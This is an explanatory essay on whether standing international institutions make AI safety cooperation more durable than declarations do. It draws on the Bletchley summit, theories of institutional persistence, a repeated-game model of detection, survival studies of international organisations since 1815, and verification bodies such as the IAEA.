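# What makes international cooperation on AI safety last, and whether standing joint institutions help

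## What durable cooperation means and how a permanent organisation might cause it

International cooperation on AI safety is the joint effort of governments and the companies that build advanced AI systems to deal with the dangers of those systems. They try to agree on which risks matter, test models before release, compare results and warn one another of accidents. Most of these efforts date from 2023 or later. Some are published promises, and others are offices with staff and a budget. It is an open question whether the offices last longer than the promises and, if they do, whether the staff and budget are the reason.

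The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, left behind a joint declaration and a new government office. On the first day, Britain published the declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that AI should be safe and human-centric. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) presents it as a landmark agreement on the need for joint action on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Britain also launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit (since 2025 the AI Security Institute, or AISI), a government office whose staff test such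 models.

If every minister who went to Bletchley had lost interest the following week, the institute's staff would still have been paid to test models until somebody decided to close it. The declaration would also have survived, but only as a web page. The British government was still updating that page in February 2025, after a change of ruling party.

The declaration is a declaratory commitment, meaning a published promise or statement of principle that creates no staff, budget or procedure to carry it out. The institute is a standing institution, meaning a body whose staff, budget and tasks continue between meetings without fresh agreement each time.

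### Lasting, working and helping

An arrangement is durable if it continues to operate after a shock, such as a change of government, a rivalry or a loss of members. Existing on paper is not enough, because a text can survive after everyone has lost interest in it. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018), a study of international economic organisations, leaves out bare treaties because they have no running costs, so their persistence means something different from that of a body whose members must keep paying for it. An arrangement that has never faced a shock may be durable or may just be young.

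Vitality is whether a surviving organisation still does the work its founders set it up for. In Gray's scheme, an organisation counts as alive if it holds at least one internal meeting a year and makes some progress towards its mandate. A zombie organisation keeps its offices open and continues to meet but makes little progress. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) turns this into a diagnostic method in which policymakers count an organisation's meetings and outputs and compare both with its own past to see how each is changing. Falling output with steady meetings suggests stagnation, new kinds of output suggest change, and a long fall in both meetings and output suggests decline.

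A third concept is effectiveness, which Thompson and Snidal, in *International organization*, define as an institution's real-world effect on the problem it is meant to address. They distinguish it from compliance, since members can follow a badly chosen rule perfectly without reducing the problem. Gray also warns that a very active organisation may produce work of little consequence. For example, a group of AI testing institutes could meet every quarter and publish many methods without changing how any company releases a model.

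The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) shows why an organisation's survival and regular meetings are not enough to show that cooperation has lasted. The United States created it in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. For some years members met often and made important decisions, dividing up aid and monitoring each country's recovery. The aid then wound down, and by the mid to late 1950s, according to Gray, members were still meeting regularly but the organisation was producing less, and its output mattered less. It tried to negotiate a European free trade area and failed.

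Its later history complicates the verdict, because the regular meetings gave members a forum for renegotiating the organisation's role. In 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with new work in economic statistics, country reviews and development aid. Gray concludes that a dormant body can be worth keeping because it holds legal authority and institutional memory that members can easily reactivate. That seems right, but the same argument could be made for keeping any dormant body, and only a later revival shows which ones were worth keeping.

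### From a signed text to a staff with access

Organisation comes in degrees. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, place international institutions along a spectrum with unwritten norms near one end and treaty-based organisations with permanent secretariats near the other. Between them lie groups of states that share an expectation about their purpose and meet regularly, but have no independent staff. For AI safety the useful steps are these:

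| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Declaration | Common wording to which critics can later hold the signatories |
| Recurring meeting | The expectation of facing the same people again |
| Network with a coordinator | Somebody responsible for the agenda and for follow-up between meetings |
| Secretariat | Permanent staff who serve the members, run daily work and keep the files |
| Joint team | Specialists from several members doing one task together, so that each sees what the others see |
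| Evaluation body with its own staff and access | First-hand findings that the party under test did not select |

Much of world politics happens on the second and third steps. The G8 held annual summits prepared by a corps of officials, but no legal agreement bound its members to what they decided. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their controls on nuclear exports through a yearly plenary and smaller meetings as needed. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, counted 31 informal organisations in 1975 and 179 in 2005, about a third of all intergovernmental organisations then active. In AI, the International Network, a group of government AI institutes that formed in November 2024 and was renamed in December 2025, belongs on the third step.

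Creating a secretariat is the step that governments hesitate over. Vabulas and Snidal point out that states can keep a secretariat from becoming independent by not making it permanent, and many do. The Alliance of Small Island States works out of the United Nations mission of its current chair. Members give up little sovereignty under this rotation, but each host gains more say over the agenda. Bodies can become more formal over time. The Basel Committee, a forum of banking supervisors, began as a largely informal body and later acquired a fixed home and a permanent secretariat, though its conclusions still have no legal force.

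Access is separate from staff. A secretariat of two hundred people knows only what members choose to tell it, whereas an evaluation team of ten with pre-release access (permission to test a model before the public can use it) may learn something that the company had missed. Someone else usually controls that access. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), on the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with ten companies, recognised the importance of bringing together governments and AI developers, the companies that train and hold frontier models. An institute can therefore keep its staff but very quickly lose access to the models it studies.

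The scale measures how much organisation there is, not how international it is. AISI has staff and tests models, but it answers to one government. A joint secretariat with three employees would be more international but might accomplish far less.

### Four explanations of persistence

Scholars of international relations have offered several reasons why cooperation persists, and they disagree about how much work the organisation itself is doing.

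Realists, who think power and national interest drive world politics, believe a permanent organisation does very little to make cooperation last. They argue that institutions reflect what powerful states want and last only as long as those states still want it. Realists allow for some delay, because governments do not reconsider every commitment every year. But they predict that an arrangement will collapse or continue in name only fairly soon after a leading member's interests change, even if it has a large staff. On this view, cooperation on AI depends on what the US and Chinese governments want, not on how its institutions are organised.

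Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) sets out the main rival view. Bargaining between states is difficult because information is poor and no court enforces the deals. An institution makes bargaining easier by giving members a common forum and better information about one another. Building a new institution would require another difficult negotiation, so members will keep an imperfect one for as long as its benefits exceed the cost of running it. Each further issue is also easier to handle inside an existing body than outside one. If Keohane is right, institutions should survive moderate shocks and take on new business. They should end when a shock wipes out their benefits or when members find a cheaper substitute.

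Constructivists explain lasting cooperation by habit and legitimacy. Officials who have followed a rule for years stop treating it as a choice and come to see it as what a respectable government does. Thompson and Snidal describe the related claim that states follow norms even against their material interest because they value belonging to a community with rules. On this account, age and routine should protect an arrangement, and some norms should survive without a secretariat. Even the oldest AI bodies have existed for only a few years, so they would have little of this protection.

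The fourth explanation, from the sociology of organisations, is that staff want the body they work for to continue, so they look for another task when its original one is done or hopeless. A changing mandate is a sign of this. The World Bank was created to finance post-war reconstruction, but the Marshall Plan superseded that purpose, and the Bank spent the 1950s making a narrow range of infrastructure and energy loans. In the 1960s its president, George Woods, reorganised it around development and economic research. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade after 1975, turned to security in 1990 and now has what many observers consider the most effective peacekeeping machinery in Africa.

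Gray's 2018 article adds a condition to the staff explanation. Organisations with similar goals compete for good people, and a secretariat stays active if it can attract them and is free enough to act on its own judgement. If its location is unattractive or its posts have little power, it ends up with staff who cannot do much. Government AI institutes find this condition harder to meet because they recruit from the same labour market as AI developers.

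An organisation's survival does little to show which of these explanations is right, because all of them can account for it. The circumstances in which it changed are better evidence. When the OEEC ran out of work, its members used the existing forum to design a successor, much as Keohane would expect. The World Bank's change of direction owes more to its own leadership, though newly independent countries were also asking for development finance, and without that demand Woods might not have succeeded. Gray's 2026 brief separates two failures that look the same from outside. Members may be unwilling to authorise anything meaningful, or they may be willing while the organisation lacks the people or skills to respond. A bigger secretariat can fix only the second problem.

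### Cheating, detection and the weight of the future

One explanation of how an organisation could make cooperation last starts from the folk theorem, a long-established result in economics. According to this theorem, parties who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation without any authority above them, provided they care enough about the future. Thompson and Snidal describe how this answered the realist claim that states cannot cooperate without a world government.

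Suppose two sides have agreed not to release certain AI models before testing them for dangerous capabilities. In each round, each side keeps the agreement or cheats. A side earns R per round while both cooperate, and T in a round in which it cheats without the other noticing. After cooperation collapses, each earns P per round. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. If one side cheats, the other discovers it with probability p each round, and discovery ends the agreement for good. Each side values a payoff one round away at d times its value today, a payoff two rounds away at d² times, and so on.

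Cheating once brings an immediate gain of T − R. With probability p the other side finds out, and the cheat then loses R − P in every later round. Those later rounds, each weighted by its distance, add up to d/(1 − d). The expected loss is therefore p(R − P) multiplied by d/(1 − d), and cooperation holds when this is at least as large as the gain. Rearranging gives the condition

d ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + p(R − P)).

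A side that plans to cheat in every round until caught faces the same bet again each time, so its threshold is identical.

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, cheating gains 2 now and risks losing 2 in each later round. If the other side catches one violation in four, the required d is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. If it catches every violation, the required d falls to 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. Better detection therefore lets less patient parties cooperate. An evaluation body with access to both sides' models can raise p, the chance of detection, as can any other reliable source of information, including a party's own intelligence service. A secretariat with no access leaves p roughly unchanged and would have to support cooperation through one of the other mechanisms.

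By the same formula, better monitoring can make up for political uncertainty, up to a point. The weight d includes the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose each side is patient, with a weight of 0.95, but sees a 20 per cent chance in each round that an election or an unrelated dispute will end the deal. Its effective d is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. If one violation in four is detected, the agreement fails before any election takes place, because neither side expects it to last long enough to be worth honouring. Raising the detection rate p to about a third restores the agreement.

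The point comes quickly if the gain from cheating is very large. If T is 20, which might be reasonable if a secret lead in AI were very valuable, cooperation requires a d of about 0.89 even with perfect detection. If the lead were decisive, there would be no later rounds in which to punish cheating, and the model would not apply.

The model leaves out other things too. Its detection produces no false alarms, while a real evaluator may accuse an honest party and wreck a sound agreement. The two sides in the model are equally strong and each has a single will, but real governments contain ministries that disagree, and companies have to consider investors and competitors. Punishment in the model lasts forever, whereas real parties often reconcile, which weakens the threat. Realists would add that states care about being ahead of their rivals as well as about their own payoff. The condition also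 shows only that cooperation can hold once both sides expect it. Mutual cheating is stable too, and the model includes no way for the parties to move from cheating to cooperation.

Some cooperation doesn't need a permanent organisation. If every institute only wants to report test results in the same format, none gains by deviating, so they can agree on a format at a meeting and write it down. Thompson and Snidal distinguish these coordination problems from those where states can gain by cheating and, in theory, should set up monitoring and enforcement. A secretariat may look idle because the problem it handles never required one.

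The largest omission is what determines p. In practice the parties decide how closely anyone may watch them, and a party that intends to cheat has a strong reason to refuse close monitoring.

### Members who would have cooperated anyway

Strong institutions may last because governments built them where they already wanted to cooperate. This selection effect could account for all of the apparent benefit of permanent organisation. Thompson and Snidal trace the idea to George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued in 1996 that states write agreements to reflect their existing interests, so complying requires little change. Gray (2020), in *Life, Death, Inertia, Change*, points readers to Jana von Stein's article on the question, "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?"

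An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose 100 arrangements have keen members and 100 have reluctant ones. Keen arrangements survive 90 per cent of the time and reluctant ones 30 per cent, and a secretariat makes no difference to either. But keen members are more likely to set one up, so 80 of the keen arrangements have secretariats and only 20 of the reluctant ones do. Overall, 78 per cent of arrangements with a secretariat survive, against 42 per cent of those without. A researcher who could not observe keenness would report that secretariats nearly double the chance of survival.

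Bletchley is a small real example. The declaration asked for little, and both the United States and China joined it. The next day's statement on testing dealt more directly with the companies' models, and China is not among the countries it lists. It hardly matters here whether China declined or was not asked. The more demanding arrangement had fewer and more like-minded members, and if it lasts longer, that membership will be one reason.

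Selection can also bias the comparison the other way. Gray's 2018 article notes a theory that incompatible states should give their organisations more autonomy because cooperation between them is harder. If strong organisations tend to work on the hardest problems, a raw comparison will understate what they achieve. The direction of the bias has to be worked out case by case.

One way to make progress is to compare bodies that have similar purposes but are organised differently. Roger observes that organisations dealing with money laundering, banking or measurement standards often differ in formality from one region to the next, although the problem is much the same. He argues that the form depends heavily on domestic politics in powerful states, where officials choose informal bodies to keep their own freedom of action and politicians choose them to get around opponents at home. This helps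 the researcher because the amount of organisation then depends partly on domestic politics and not only on how much the members want to cooperate. But it also complicates the comparison, because an arrangement designed to avoid domestic opponents is in danger when those opponents take office, whatever its staffing.

The other way is to follow one body through a shock. The baseline then already includes the members' original enthusiasm, and what changes is their interest. If a leading government turns hostile and the body carries on with its work, the enthusiasm that founded it cannot be the full explanation. The body's vitality has to be measured against its own earlier record, because if survival were enough, every zombie would be a success. It also helps to compare the body with a less organised arrangement that met the same shock, since some shocks are mild enough for everything to survive.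 The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 comes close to allowing this comparison, because it reached the summit declarations, the network of institutes and the American institute within the same few months.

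## How long international organisations have lasted since 1815

States have been founding formal international organisations since 1815, when the Congress of Vienna provided for a commission to oversee navigation on the Rhine. Enough have been founded and have ended since then to check whether a permanent staff helps an organisation last. Many no longer exist, although as late as 1998 the political economist Susan Strange was asking why international organisations never die. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites another scholar's census of 561 organisations, of which 218, or 39 per cent, no longer exist.

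The census covers intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and records what happened to each up to 2015. It includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The 218 organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. Of these, about 22 per cent ended within ten years of their founding, and just over half within twenty.

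The median international organisation lasts about 65 years in the sample that Debre and Dijkstra analyse, which includes surviving organisations. The 23-year average is not a life expectancy, because it leaves out the 343 organisations that still existed, some of them more than a century old. The risk of ending is highest in an organisation's first two or three decades and levels off at around age 40.

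Cooperation did not always stop when an organisation ended. Successors took over from 61 of the organisations in the census, and another 40 merged with an existing body or were absorbed by one. Members formally dissolved 58 and simply stopped using 48.

### Which organisations died

About a quarter of existing international organisations ended in the 1930s, and 29 per cent in the 1940s. The rate fell to 5 per cent in the 1980s, then rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Political upheaval clearly matters, but most organisations survived even the worst decades, so the census also compares the kinds of organisation that survived with the kinds that ended.

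Twenty-eight per cent of global organisations ended, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. Organisations with many members were also less likely to end. One possible reason is that an organisation with many different members can remain useful to some even if others lose interest, whereas a regional crisis may affect every member of a regional body at once. General-purpose organisations also seem to have been less likely to end than those devoted to economic cooperation, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

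The contrast between technical and security bodies is sharper. Compared with economic organisations of the same age, technical or scientific ones had a little under half the risk of dying outright, and security ones had about 1.8 times the risk. These figures exclude successions and mergers. Security bodies often lose their purpose when alliances shift. Technical bodies provide something governments want under almost any political arrangement, and when they do end, another organisation often takes over their work.

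The First World War shows the pattern on a small scale. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 31 were still working ten years after the peace settlement, and these had on average twice as many members as the other 16. The survivors included the telegraph and postal unions and the bureau for weights and measures. Regional bodies in Europe fared much worse. Only three survived, including the Danube and Rhine commissions.

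The river commissions were regional and politically sensitive, but they had large organisations. Both ran their own vessels and carried out major engineering works. The Danube commission also collected dues from ships and could borrow on private markets. After the war, the victors removed Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from it but kept it running. The ships and revenue may help explain why the commissions lasted, but the census can't be used to test this because it doesn't measure staff or budgets. Its author doubted that anyone could compare these fairly across two centuries.

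### What the size of the staff explains

To measure how long international organisations last, Debre and Dijkstra drew a sample of 150 from the 534 in the Correlates of War dataset, a standard academic register. They stratified the sample so that each combination of policy field and region had its proper share. They then added the most prominent organisations that the draw had missed, from a group that includes the United Nations, NATO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). This helps the sample cover the organisations that matter, but tilts it slightly towards large organisations that survived.

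They also separate three kinds of ending. An organisation dies if nobody carries on its operations after it falls below three members, holds no plenary meeting for ten years or loses its secretariat. It is replaced if a new body takes over, as the World Trade Organization did from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It is integrated if an existing body absorbs it, as the European Union absorbed the Schengen arrangements on open borders. By 2014, 89 of the 150 organisations were still alive, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9, too few to analyse, had been integrated.

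Their method is a survival model, which estimates how an organisation's features change its risk of ending. The basic quantity is the hazard, roughly the chance that an organisation which has reached a given age will end in the following year. In the version they use, the Cox model, the hazard at age t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk that may rise or fall with age in any way. Each x is a feature, such as having a large staff, and each b is the weight that best fits the record. The calculation compares each organisation that died with all the others that had reached the age at which it died. Organisations that still existed in 2014 count as having lasted at least that long, which avoids the problem with the 23-year average. The exponential of b is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means half the risk at every age, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

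The dividing line for staff size is 50 permanent employees. Smaller secretariats mostly arrange meetings, translate and give legal advice, while larger ones usually have policy divisions that help write and carry out members' decisions. Staff size does not always rise with the number of members. A Latin American organisation for plant and animal health had eight founding states and a staff of 300, but the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports has 42 members and a staff of 13.

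From 1815 to 2014, organisations with more than 50 staff had a risk of death about 77 per cent lower than that of otherwise similar small organisations (hazard ratio 0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.80). After 1945, when better data on members' preferences are available, the hazard ratio is 0.11.

The interval is very wide. Suppose, for illustration, that a small organisation has a steady 2 per cent chance of ceasing to exist each year. Out of 100 such organisations, 36 would survive fifty years. With a hazard ratio of 0.23, 79 would survive, but the number would be 45 at the weak end of the interval and 93 at the strong end. The study therefore gives good reason to think that large secretariats are associated with survival, but only a rough idea of how strongly.

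Death and replacement have different causes for international organisations. The hazard ratios below, with 95 per cent intervals, are calculated from Debre and Dijkstra's coefficients and standard errors for 1945 to 2014.

| Feature | Death | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.59) | 2.6 (0.5 to 13) |
| Medium or high institutionalisation | 0.75 (0.24 to 2.3) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.86) |
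| Flexible treaty and voting rules | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4) | 1.5 (0.4 to 6.2) |
| Members' UN votes one unit further apart | 0.74 (0.23 to 2.4) | 5.9 (1.3 to 26) |
| Armed conflict between members | 0.95 (0.34 to 2.6) | 4.1 (0.2 to 75) |

Institutionalisation means formal powers and procedures, such as courts, arbitration or ways to enforce decisions. It seems to protect an organisation from replacement, presumably because members don't want to negotiate these again. Disagreement among members makes replacement more likely, perhaps because they give up on the old rules and start afresh. A large staff doesn't appear to prevent replacement. Employees have less to fear from it, since they often help set up the new body and may move there themselves.

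### The null result for flexible treaties

Debre and Dijkstra find no support for the usual theory that flexible agreements last longer. Negotiators spend a lot of effort on this flexibility, writing clauses that let members withdraw, amend the treaty or reinterpret a loosely worded mandate. For 1815 to 2014, the hazard ratio for a flexible design is almost exactly 1, which means that flexibility was associated with almost no difference in an organisation's risk of ending.

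That is weaker evidence against flexibility than it sounds. The interval runs from 0.43 to 2.3, so flexible rules might more than halve the risk of death or more than double it. Treaties also tend to follow the same template, and only around a quarter leave out either an amendment or a withdrawal procedure. With so little variation, these rules cannot explain much about which organisations die.

Majority voting is a partial exception, because organisations that allow it have a higher risk of death than consensus bodies in their early years and a lower risk later. Based on the coefficients, the two risks are equal at about 13 years. Of the 60 organisations in the sample that allow majority voting, 12 died, on average after 15 years. Perhaps members who lose votes leave or lose interest early on, and those who remain form stable coalitions. Debre and Dijkstra suggest the part about coalitions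 but don't test it.

This exception also qualifies the paper's headline claim that secretariat size is the only significant variable explaining the death of organisations. The results show a changing effect of majority voting. They also suggest that organisations with a specific task become more vulnerable as they age, although that effect is significant in only one of the three full models.

### How far to trust the staff result

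The staff data are the weakest point. Exact numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing figures are for organisations that failed. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, Debre and Dijkstra counted the organisation as small. If a failed organisation had a hundred employees but left few records, this rule could count it as small and make small organisations look more fragile than they were. Only 36 organisations in the sample died, four of them large, so a few such errors could change the estimate a lot.

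A second worry is that an organisation might be small because it was already failing and losing staff, since the staff figure comes from the last year in which it appears. But Debre and Dijkstra checked earlier yearbooks, decade by decade, and found that few organisations ever crossed the threshold of 50 staff and only two shrank noticeably. This resolves most of the worry for organisations since the 1950s.

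The selection effect is harder to deal with. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that organisations may be strong precisely when major powers invest in them. They say they take no side on this and claim only that design and survival are related. The model adjusts for wars between members, the balance of power among them and how differently they vote at the United Nations, but these variables don't measure how much governments want a particular organisation. For example, two countries may disagree on most UN resolutions and still badly want a working river commission.

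In their conclusion, they go further than this caution allows, describing secretariat staff as fighting hard for the survival of large organisations and predicting that such bodies are here to stay. Their supporting cases include the IMF, which many observers thought had outlived its usefulness before the 2008 financial crisis. Its staff then helped give it a new role, including lending to wealthy economies. Yet the crisis had also created enormous demand for emergency loans. The case is consistent with capable staff seizing an opportunity, but it doesn't show that they would have saved the IMF without one.

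### Why the census and the staff study differ

The census links how long organisations last to membership, purpose and political upheaval. Debre and Dijkstra link it to staff, and find no clear effect of the number of members or of conflict between them. Much of this disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things.

The census has no staff variable, and organisations with more members usually have bigger budgets, so membership may be standing in for staff. The census also counts members at the end of an organisation's life, or in 2015 if it still existed then. Organisations gain members as they age and lose them when they are failing, so a long life will produce a large final membership even if size does nothing to prolong life. When Debre and Dijkstra instead count members in each year, the effect of membership disappears. Their study includes only 36 deaths, though,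 so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The definition of death makes less difference than one might expect. The 218 deaths in the census include successions and mergers, which Debre and Dijkstra treat separately. The census also has a second analysis that counts only outright deaths, and there technical bodies and organisations with many members still survive better. The differences between regions fade, so the high mortality of European organisations partly reflects how often Europeans reorganised them.

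The two results on political upheaval are compatible. Debre and Dijkstra's conflict variable records whether members of the same organisation fought each other in a given year, so it misses the collapse of the Soviet Union, which ended several organisations without such a war. Three of the four large bodies that died in their sample did so after a massive shock: the League of Nations, the Allied commission that ran the occupied Rhineland, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. A reasonable reading is that shocks cause many of the deaths and that organisations with few staff are the most likely to die. Debre and Dijkstra say something close to this, but their published models do not test whether staff matter more during a shock.

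### Alive on paper

In the figures so far, each organisation is either alive or dead. Gray sorted economic organisations since 1950 by vitality and found that about 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were "zombies" and around 10 per cent were dead. Her dead category includes inactive bodies that never meet but still have a formal secretariat. Typically, members stop paying their dues and send fewer and more junior delegates, until the organisation cannot hire staff or hold important meetings.

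These shares limit what the survival studies can tell us. Under Debre and Dijkstra's rules, an organisation counts as alive if it has a secretariat with an address and holds one plenary meeting every ten years, so a zombie can easily qualify. A large staff might keep an organisation in existence without keeping it useful, and the hazard ratio for death would look just as impressive. Gray's own explanation concerns the quality and independence of the staff, which a headcount does not measure.

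The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of five North African states, shows how much an organisation's classification as dormant or dead depends on the rule used. It went dormant within months of its founding in the late 1980s but kept convening meetings until 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency. An attempt to revive it in 2001 collapsed because the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away. Gray describes a full meeting in 2012, the first in eighteen years. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, date its last plenary to 2007 and count it as dead, though they note that its secretariat still operates.

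Renaming makes stagnation look like rapid turnover if a researcher counts each name change as one organisation ending and another starting. Central American states gave their integration scheme three names with little change in members or mandate, and Central Asian states went through five versions of theirs in about twenty years. Some bodies are also inactive for good reason. The Regional Security System in the Caribbean has done little since the invasion of Grenada in 1983 apart from occasional exercises, but its members may want it mainly for emergencies.

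### Large organisations that died all the same

Dijkstra and Debre later looked for exceptions to their 2020 finding. They call an organisation major if it has at least half of the world's states as members, strong formal powers, or 50 or more staff. The register lists 16 of the 153 major organisations (10 per cent) as dead, compared with 33 per cent of the 381 minor ones. Only 5 per cent of organisations with 50 or more staff have died, and none of the eleven that meet all three criteria has.

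They then went through the records by hand and added five more deaths. All five organisations had about 50 staff or more, which raises the number of deaths in that group from six to eleven, or about 9 per cent. Large organisations still die far less often than small ones. But the usual yearbook has no staff figure for one of the additions, the International Refugee Organization, which had nearly 2,900 international staff at its height. Gaps like this could exaggerate the staff effect in the earlier study.

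The 21 deaths had many causes:

| What ended the organisation | Organisations |
|---|---|
| The leading power declined | Comecon, Warsaw Treaty Organization, Commonwealth Air Transport Council |
| The task was finished or the mandate ran out | International Refugee Organization, Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, Rhineland High Commission |
| Members fell out | Arab Maghreb Union |
| States wanted a more ambitious order after 1945 | League of Nations, International Institute of Agriculture, and four technical bodies for public health, air law, mapping and the classification of diseases |
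| A competing organisation did the work | Western European Union, Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics |
| Privatisation | African and Malagasy Coffee Organisation, International Telecommunications Satellite Organization |
| Mismanagement, or war in the host country | Central American Research Institute for Industry, Kagera River organisation |
| No cause given | European Atomic Energy Community, Moselle pollution commission |

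Dijkstra and Debre admit that several of the organisations listed as dead are doubtful cases. The Moselle commission still has a working secretariat in Trier. In 2020, Dijkstra and Debre argued that it would be wrong to call the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation dead, because the OECD carried on from the same Paris headquarters. They put the true number of dead organisations at between one and two dozen.

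The International Refugee Organization is the clearest case of an organisation that closed despite having had a large staff. States set it up in 1946 for people displaced by the war in Europe, and it helped about 1.5 million of them through camps and resettlement. By 1952 it had closed. Its main assets were refugee camps in Western Europe, which had little value once the people had left. The United States paid more than half of the budget and wanted to end the arrangement. The staff fell from nearly 2,900 in 1949 to 677 at the end of 1951, and Dijkstra and Debre found no drive among them to keep the organisation open.

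Refugees elsewhere still needed help, so the need for cooperation remained. The UN High Commissioner for Refugees took up this wider problem with a budget of 300,000 dollars and no operating funds from the United Nations. Its predecessor, the refugee organisation, had spent about 150 million dollars on operations alone. Yet the small office soon expanded its mandate and activities, and it lasted longer than its predecessor. In this case, the number of staff at the start was a poor guide to how long the office would last. It mattered more that the refugee problem continued and that the office could stretch its mandate.

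### When leading members leave

Members can also abandon an organisation one at a time. The case histories are more informative about the departure of a powerful state than the 2020 survival model, which has no variable for it. The model's closest variable, a yearly measure of how power is distributed among the members, shows no clear effect on an organisation's risk of death.

Japan left the League of Nations in 1933 after its conflict with China over Manchuria. Germany left the same year and Italy in 1937. The League expelled the Soviet Union after the invasion of Finland in 1939, and the United States had never joined. By the usual rules, the League lasted until its members dissolved it in 1946, but it had failed as a system of collective security years earlier. Even Britain and France, the last permanent members of its council, preferred to deal with Italy outside the League.

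The departures also influenced the allies' decision to replace the League. The allies needed both the Soviet Union and the United States in the post-war order, but the Soviet Union was openly hostile to the League, which had expelled it, and the American Senate had kept the United States out. The allies therefore took on the work of negotiating a new organisation. League officials could do little to resist, because their headquarters in Geneva was cut off and their colleagues were scattered from Princeton to London. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, they initially had no assigned seats. Some of the League's experience survived, because about 200 of its officials later worked for the United Nations, which also took over the League's buildings and archives.

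Withdrawing money is a milder form of exit, and organisations with large secretariats have coped with it better. When the United States stopped contributing to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in 2011, UNESCO's own staff led the response to the budget crisis. After the United States announced in 2018 that it would no longer fund the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency persuaded other governments to pledge more. By contrast, the African and Malagasy Coffee Organisation had nine members and six staff, and the withdrawal of a key state led to its privatisation.

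Judging by these cases, an organisation's employees can help to replace a lost contribution if other members still want the work done. They can do much less when the departing state is essential to the task. Other governments could pay for schools in refugee camps after the United States stopped, but no other state could replace Japan and Germany in a collective security system that was meant to restrain them.

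### What follows for AI

Hardly any arrangement on AI safety would qualify for these datasets. They leave out agreements between only two states, informal networks without a secretariat, bodies whose members are companies, and offices that belong to a single government. The census also excludes bodies that existing international organisations create, so even an AI panel inside the United Nations would not count. The 39 per cent death rate and the 77 per cent lower risk for large secretariats are therefore not forecasts for AI institutions.

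Some of these findings may still apply to AI safety. The arrangements that began in 2023 or later are all at the age when formal organisations most often end, so their survival to date is weak evidence of durability. The contrast between technical and security bodies also seems relevant. Institutes that agree on a common way to report test results resemble the telegraph and postal unions. An agreement between rival powers to limit the systems they build would be much closer to a security organisation, which suggests it would be less likely to last.

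The evidence is mixed for informal bodies such as the International Network. Debre and Dijkstra question how durable looser forms of cooperation can be, because flexible treaties have fared poorly. But they also report that Vabulas and Snidal, in later work, found informal intergovernmental organisations "remarkably durable". One reason may be that these bodies cost so little that no government bothers to end them, in which case their survival is weak evidence that they are active. The historical record applies even less to bodies made up of companies, since companies can go bankrupt or buy one another, while member states rarely disappear.

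Government AI institutes have permanent staff, but they are national agencies, so research on domestic agencies may be a closer comparison. The political scientist David Lewis, whom Debre and Dijkstra quote, found that an agency's risk of termination rises when its opponents gain power. An international secretariat can turn to other members when one government becomes hostile, as the agency for Palestinian refugees did. A national institute depends on a single government for its budget and legal authority, so a large staff may protect it much less than it would a secretariat.

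## Joint bodies for dangerous technologies between rival states, 1957 to the 2020s

The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The two superpowers had little to fear from the checks, because they already had the bomb and wanted to keep others from getting it. Almost all other countries have since agreed, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, to let the agency account for all their nuclear material.

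The agency has outlasted the Soviet Union and several disputes among its members, including one in 1982 over Israel's right to take part, when the United States walked out. Its record in North Korea is less reassuring. In 1992 inspectors took samples there that did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made, but no government found a response that worked for long. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

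Rival states have built several other joint bodies for dangerous technologies. These are a closer comparison for AI safety than a postal union is, because their members have far more reason to cheat. The bodies vary widely in how much organisation they have. The staff and budget figures for the IAEA and the two weapons conventions are rounded and date from the 2020s.

| Arrangement | Began | Staff and money | Powers | Under strain |
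|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | 2,500 staff; €400 million a year | Inspects nuclear material, reports breaches to the UN Security Council | Survived the Cold War; lost North Korea |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 500 staff; €80 million a year | Inspects weapons stocks and chemical plants | Gained powers during the dispute over Syria |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 3 or 4 staff since 2006; one or two million dollars a year | None to inspect | Survived a huge Soviet violation that it could not detect |
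| Brazilian-Argentine nuclear agency (ABACC) | 1991 | 12 officers, 11 support staff and 100 inspectors on call; the two governments pay | Inspects all nuclear material in both countries | Kept inspecting through every change of government |
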